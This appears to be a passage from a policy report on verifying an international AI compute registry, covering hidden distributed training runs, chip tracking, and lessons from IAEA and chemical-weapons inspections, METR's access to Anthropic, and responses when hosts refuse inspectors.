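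Rahman expects such programs to work well against companies and poorly against states. If the law works, an employee of an American cloud company can call a regulator without losing their job or going to prison. Someone on a secret military project might face prison or worse for the same call, and the verifier's government could do little to protect them.

Tracking researchers may be easier than recruiting whistleblowers. Barnett argues that few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to move many of the best into a secret program without anyone noticing. States could track these researchers and interview them regularly about their work. If a dozen well-known engineers stopped publishing and were never available for an interview, the verifier would have good reason to ask where they were.

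This is one of the cheaper ideas, but it is better at detecting a new research program than a repeated training run, because a small team could copy a method that already works. Barnett also warns that interviews will reveal much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

### Training spread over many small sites

The size of a site matters less if a state can train one model across many sites. Training normally requires fast connections because updates are exchanged constantly. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then compress their changes, send them over the internet and average them.

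The largest published run of this kind that Rahman knew of in spring 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. Its developers used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and their machines spent 94.5% of the time computing instead of waiting for data. The model was as good as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, after training on much less text. The run shows that the method works at about a two-hundredth of the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

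Beyond that, the evidence comes from Rahman's simulation of sites no more powerful than 16 H100s, the limit in the 2025 draft treaty. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments. In it, hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $31 million, and hardware for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies drift apart as the number of sites grows, so averaging them wastes more of the work. Small sites also lack the memory for a large model, and training a small model for too long brings little improvement. As a result, the larger run would cost about 120 times as much for roughly three times the useful training.

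Hidden sites could be much larger than 16 chips, since a registry with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have little reason to track clusters that small. Larger sites also lose less of their output to poor coordination. Five hidden sites with 10,000 H100s each would together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, even if they lost half their output this way. For a registry, a few medium-sized sites are therefore a more plausible danger than thousands of tiny ones.

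Using several sites for a run also gives the verifier more chances to find one. If it had a 20% chance of finding each of the five sites, and these chances were independent, it would find at least one 67% of the time. Records or staff there might then lead to the others. Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at once, because the newest methods can keep a run going after some sites drop out.

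Rahman also rates the possible countermeasures. These are judgments, since nobody has tried the measures against a secret run:

| Measure | Against a company | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

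Internet monitoring works poorly because each site needs less bandwidth than an ordinary American household has, and most traffic is encrypted. The memory limit would mainly help a treaty that covers very small clusters. Rahman estimates the limit would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half.

### Following the chips instead

A chip inventory works against all these methods of hiding because they all need chips. It is more useful when a run is spread across sites, because the run is less efficient and the state must hide more chips to get the same model. The five sites in the example would use 50,000 H100s, which should appear in the inventory. A verifier who could show that 50,000 were missing would know that something was wrong without finding any of the sites.

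Koopmanschap and Barten add that if states track every new chip from the factory, hidden sites can't grow, so the verifier has to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. They still consider this search the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds fall. But because progress might be easier on other parts, they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it.

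The difficulty is finding chips that manufacturers sold before the registry began. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may have no accurate paperwork. Governments that expect an agreement might also stockpile chips before it takes effect. A state could combine old, unlisted chips with newer, listed ones in the same run, because recent methods can use different types of hardware together.

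Waiting wouldn't solve the problem of undeclared chips, because the same chips can train a better model every year as methods improve. The best time to find them is at the first declaration, before their owner has had years to prepare a consistent explanation for their absence.

Even an honest state may be unable to prove that it has no hidden chips. Barnett points out that both governments may keep large numbers of chips in sensitive military data centers. Satellites can show that such a site exists and roughly how much power it uses, but the rival government can't check the chips there against the inventory unless someone it trusts can go inside.

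## Whether inspectors will be let in

Governments sometimes sign an agreement to admit inspectors and later turn them away. North Korea did this in 1993, and Iran has kept the IAEA out of its most important nuclear sites since June 2025. In both countries, inspectors had already found evidence that contradicted what the state had told them, and the difficulty was deciding how to respond.

### North Korea's plutonium

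North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May the country sent the IAEA an initial report declaring a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, where it said it had extracted a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Hans Blix, who then led the agency, visited that month. Officials told him that the country's only earlier experience was a 1970s experiment that had produced a few grams.

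Inspectors in North Korea took samples of plutonium and of the waste left over from extracting it. The composition of both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so a batch of plutonium should match its waste. By July 1992 it was becoming clear that these samples didn't match, which implied that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown to inspectors. The analyses also pointed to several extraction operations instead of one. Blix told the UN Security Council that the samples were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993).

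The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was false, but they couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. Blix said it could be grams or kilograms, and one significant quantity is 8 kg. Inspectors of a registry could have the same problem. If a chip held a hash that matched no declared run, they would know that the declaration was incomplete, but not whether the missing run had used 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

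The waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, so one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would leave 1,600. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores at Nyongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center. Agency officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-story building containing military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower story, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

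On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agreement allows special inspections, which go beyond routine ones, when a state's own information isn't enough. The agency had never demanded one at an undeclared site. IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives North Korea's two objections, that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that the agency was using intelligence from a third party. The agency answered that calling a site military didn't exempt it from inspection. It offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples.

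The complaint about intelligence matters for a registry because a rival's satellites and spies are the most likely source of evidence about a hidden data center. An agreement should settle in advance whether inspectors may act on such evidence and how much of it the accused state may see.

On 25 February the agency's board declared the access "essential and urgent". Under the agreement, the board can then demand action without first settling the dispute. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. Withdrawal takes three months, and the inspection agreement stayed in force during that time, but North Korea still refused to receive inspectors. On 1 April the board found that North Korea was in breach and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. The refusal alone was enough for the board to report North Korea to the Security Council.

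### Sixteen years of partial access

The Security Council called on North Korea to comply, and in June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal. It let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. By December Blix was reporting that this no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor. Inspectors had wanted to measure the fuel to check North Korea's claim that it was the reactor's first load, because an earlier load could have supplied undeclared plutonium. The way the operators removed the fuel made the claim impossible to check.

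In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory in exchange for new power reactors. Inspectors stayed at Nyongbyon for eight years to check the freeze, but North Korea never agreed to the work needed to check its 1992 report, even after 17 rounds of technical talks. In 2000 the agency estimated that this work would take three to four years with full cooperation.

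In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program, and in November the consortium supplying the reactors suspended the fuel oil promised under the deal. The freeze ended within weeks, as North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors came back in 2007 to monitor another shutdown and left again in April 2009. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* states that the agency has never been able to verify the 1992 report.

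Inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration within about two months of their first visit, so detection worked better there than at Tokai or THORP, but the response failed. John Carlson, writing for 38 North, a website about North Korea, expects the country to resist giving inspectors a right of access everywhere. He thinks an agreement that limits inspectors to the access North Korea accepts in writing might ease its fears, though some nuclear material would then remain outside verification. Such an agreement would be a poor model for a registry, because a state could carry out an undeclared training run anywhere the agreement didn't cover.

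### Iran's uranium

Iran and the IAEA have argued for nearly twenty years about when a state has to declare a plant it is building. The agency's older rule allowed a state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A newer rule requires the state to submit the design as soon as it decides to build. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003 and renounced it in 2007, which the agency said Iran could not do alone. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant it was already building inside a mountain at Fordow, and under the older rule this notice was not late. A registry would lead to the same argument unless the agreement said whether notice was due when a developer reserved the chips or when the run began.

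In 2019 and 2020, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. After the agency's board criticized Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, which it had accepted under a 2015 deal that limited its nuclear program. In September 2023 it barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. A state's inspection agreement lets it reject individual inspectors, so Iran could weaken the inspections without clearly breaking a rule. Few people understand both AI chips and large training runs, so losing a few inspectors would harm an AI registry more than the agency.

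Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States later joined the attack. According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), inspectors have not entered the key facilities since those attacks, and the war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged nuclear sites again. Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reports that by mid-September the agency had had almost no access to any of Iran's nuclear facilities for six months.

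An interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026 was supposed to bring nuclear inspectors back to Iran. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) describes inspections as a key part of the deal. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the deal granted access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans for it. Iran said it would discuss the bombed sites only as part of a final agreement that ended all sanctions. At a Security Council meeting in late October, Grossi was still urging Iran to let inspectors in.

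The agency reported in September 2026 that it couldn't establish the size, composition or location of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Its estimate of 440.9 kg dates from 13 June 2025. If all of that was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

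Grossi sounded more confident in July. In *国际原子能机构：尚未获准进入伊朗核设施* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he gives his general impression that the uranium is still at the sites and says the IAEA knows where it is and how much there is. He had satellite pictures and records from before the attacks, which support that impression but cannot show what the containers hold now.

New measurements might not settle the matter either. If Iran opened every site tomorrow and inspectors found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to judge whether bombs had scattered it or someone had taken it. With continuous seals and cameras, they would have known what was there just before the bombs fell and what had moved since.

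A registry would recover only partly from a gap in inspections. Inspectors could recount a data center's chips, but they couldn't measure the computation the chips had done in the meantime. A site with 100,000 H100s can finish two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, so after a gap that long the verifier would have to assume that it might have done so.

The Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear plants also give other states a reason not to declare their sites. Iran had declared some of the bombed plants, and the IAEA had inspected them for years. The declarations may not have helped the attackers, who had plenty of intelligence of their own, but a government deciding whether to list its largest data centers will still remember the bombing.

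### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger right of entry than the IAEA had in North Korea. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block it (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The council has 41 members, so an accused state would need to collect 31 votes within 12 hours.

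No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think governments hold back when a great power backs the accused. Their explanation fits Syria, which had Russia's protection. It fits Iran less well, because the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the Convention's early years but never requested an inspection.

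States probably have other reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it may expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return. The inspection could also clear a guilty state, because the host has up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site. A data center with a million H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, and its operator could delete the evidence in far less time.

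The Arms Control Association (2021) wants members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to establish a precedent for challenge inspections. That seems right, because no member has ever demanded one, and the first demand will look like an extraordinary accusation. Members may not legally block these inspections, but demanding one is still politically difficult, so a registry would do better to make short-notice visits routine from its first month.

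### What Anthropic let METR see and publish

Even a host that wants an inspection will want to withhold some information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent more than eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training computation. METR accepted no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

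METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

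Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reading of it. This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a letter on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the full assessment to a committee of the British House of Commons, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that keeping secrets from competitors did not rule out showing them to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

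METR's access was still useful, because an outsider who had seen private evidence could publicly disagree with Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

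Redactions on this scale are also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But all of this access depended on consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

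Two rival states could not simply copy the arrangement. It works for readers who trust METR, and Beijing has no reason to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company. China would want its own inspectors on the team. Anthropic would then have much more reason to worry, because those inspectors would still know whatever was redacted from the report.

### Managed access to a data center

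Managed access restricts what inspectors see in the first place. An AI inspector has less to ask for than METR did, since a registry needs to know how much computing a site did and for what, not how fast a company is improving. Some of the most direct evidence is still highly secret:

| What inspectors might ask for | What it would confirm | Why the host would refuse | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
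| Model weights | The size of the model, and that the declared run produced it | Anyone who copies them has the model | A sealed computer counts the weights and checks them against a hash |
| Training code and methods | What kind of work the chips did | A rival could train a better model with the same chips | A rerun on sealed computers that reports only whether the results match |
| Customers' requests | That chips listed as serving customers did so | Privacy law and contracts | Proofs for randomly chosen replies |
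| Cables, cameras and guard posts | That no hidden hall or connection exists | A thief or saboteur could use the layout | Escorted checks of a few places that inspectors choose |

Existing rules for managed access help with the last row. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds something has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. At a data center, similar rules might work like this:

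1. When the site joins the registry, the host files a floor plan with the number of chips in each hall and marks the areas it wants to protect.
2. Inspectors arrive at a few hours' notice and watch the exits, so that nobody can remove chips while the two sides talk.
3. The host turns off screens and covers any equipment the agreement doesn't concern.
4. Inspectors choose halls at random, then servers within them. The host opens the servers, and the chips prove their identity.
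5. If inspectors doubt what a chip has been doing, the host enters the records into a sealed computer, which reports whether they match the declaration.
6. If the host refuses any step, it has to propose another way to answer the question, and inspectors record whether it did.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar inventory, covering processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Developers would file it privately, as states do with the IAEA, because confidentiality may make them more willing to declare hardware. Krawec rates the idea as hardly feasible today because no organization has the power to require such lists.

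Choosing halls at random can make up for limited access. Suppose a site has 50 halls, three of them contain undeclared training, and inspectors may enter ten. One visit has a 50% chance of including at least one of the three. If the training continues and inspectors choose ten halls at random each time, four visits have a 94% chance.

Inspection fails if a state can put an undeclared run in a hall that inspectors may never choose. But a state that runs military work in protected halls would not accept a total ban on them. An agreement could instead let each state keep a limited number of chips in closed halls, provided the power going in is measured. Three megawatts can power about 3,000 H100s, which would take 32 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The allowance would have to cover the whole country, because ten such halls together could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days. It would also have to shrink as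 chips do more computation per megawatt.

States could reduce the problem by building military data centers away from those that inspectors would visit. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. This would cost much less for a campus still being planned than for one that already combines the two.

### When the host refuses

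Managed access also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose one state in ten is cheating, nine in ten cheating states would refuse an inspection, and three in ten honest states would also refuse, to protect their secrets. A refusal then raises the chance that a state is cheating from 10% to only 25%. If managed access protected secrets well enough to cut refusals by honest states to one in twenty, a refusal would raise that chance to 67%, which a rival could reasonably act on.

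It would then need something to do. The usual last step is the Security Council, to which both the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization can refer serious cases. The United States and China each have a veto there, so a referral would be useless against either of them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also restrict a violator's rights and recommend collective measures, but both depend on a vote after the fact. The Arms Control Association wants members to spell out in advance which rights a violator risks losing. An agreement between two rivals would need responses that take effect without a vote:

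| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Odd data about a site lead to an inspection without anyone making an accusation | The host can still refuse |
| Presumption of a breach | After a deadline, both sides treat a closed site as if it had done undeclared training | It names the breach but doesn't stop the run |
| Power-off | The owner has to shut down a site that inspectors can't check | The owner may refuse that too |
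| Reciprocal suspension | The other state stops sending its own notices and admitting inspectors | Both sides lose their warning |

Automatic triggers, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor, would deal with the reluctance that has left challenge inspections unused. They would also produce false alarms. If a registry covered 400 sites and each had a 1% chance a month of setting off a trigger by accident, inspectors would make an average of 48 unnecessary visits a year. That seems tolerable, and the false alarms might help, because a visit would no longer imply guilt.

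Presuming a breach when inspectors are refused removes the benefit of delay. The board's findings against North Korea came close to such a presumption, since they rested on refusal and not on proof of diversion. For a registry, the deadline should be measured in chip-hours instead of days. If 35 million chip-hours is the significant quantity, a closed site with 100,000 H100s would reach it in about 15 days and one with a million in 35 hours. The count would have to carry over from one refusal to the next, or the owner of the smaller site could repeatedly close it for 14 days without reaching the limit.

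The power-off rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop a hidden run. Inspectors outside the fence could confirm the shutdown with a meter on the supply line, if the agreement had put one there, and satellites could see whether a large site was still giving off heat. Shutting down the chips would also erase their memory, including parts of the unfinished model. This could destroy evidence as thoroughly as the unloading of North Korea's reactor did, so the owner would first have to save the memory's contents and file hashes of them. The rule is a severe penalty for an agreement that only requires notice, and shutting down an honest owner's site might cut off customers such as hospitals or banks.

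Reciprocal suspension needs no international body, and the refusing state loses the warning it joined the registry to get. It would have little effect on a state confident of its lead. It can also escalate, as the end of the 1994 deal suggests. North Korea ordered the inspectors out only six weeks after the consortium decided to stop the oil. The consortium was responding to the enrichment program, not to a refused inspection, but its decision removed North Korea's reason to keep the cameras running.

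It makes sense to start with the mildest responses. A trigger would lead to an inspection, and refusing inspectors entry would start the count of chip-hours. The owner would have to switch the site off only when the count reached a significant quantity. Suspension is better as a last resort, and it should start with notices of future runs rather than inspections, because notices can resume at any time but a gap in monitoring is permanent.

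A state can avoid all of these by leaving the agreement. Three months' notice, the period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be long enough for 100,000 H100s to do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The agreement could require sites to stay open to inspectors until the withdrawal took effect, as North Korea's safeguards agreement did, although North Korea ignored that requirement. But announcing a withdrawal gives a rival some warning, unlike hiding a run.
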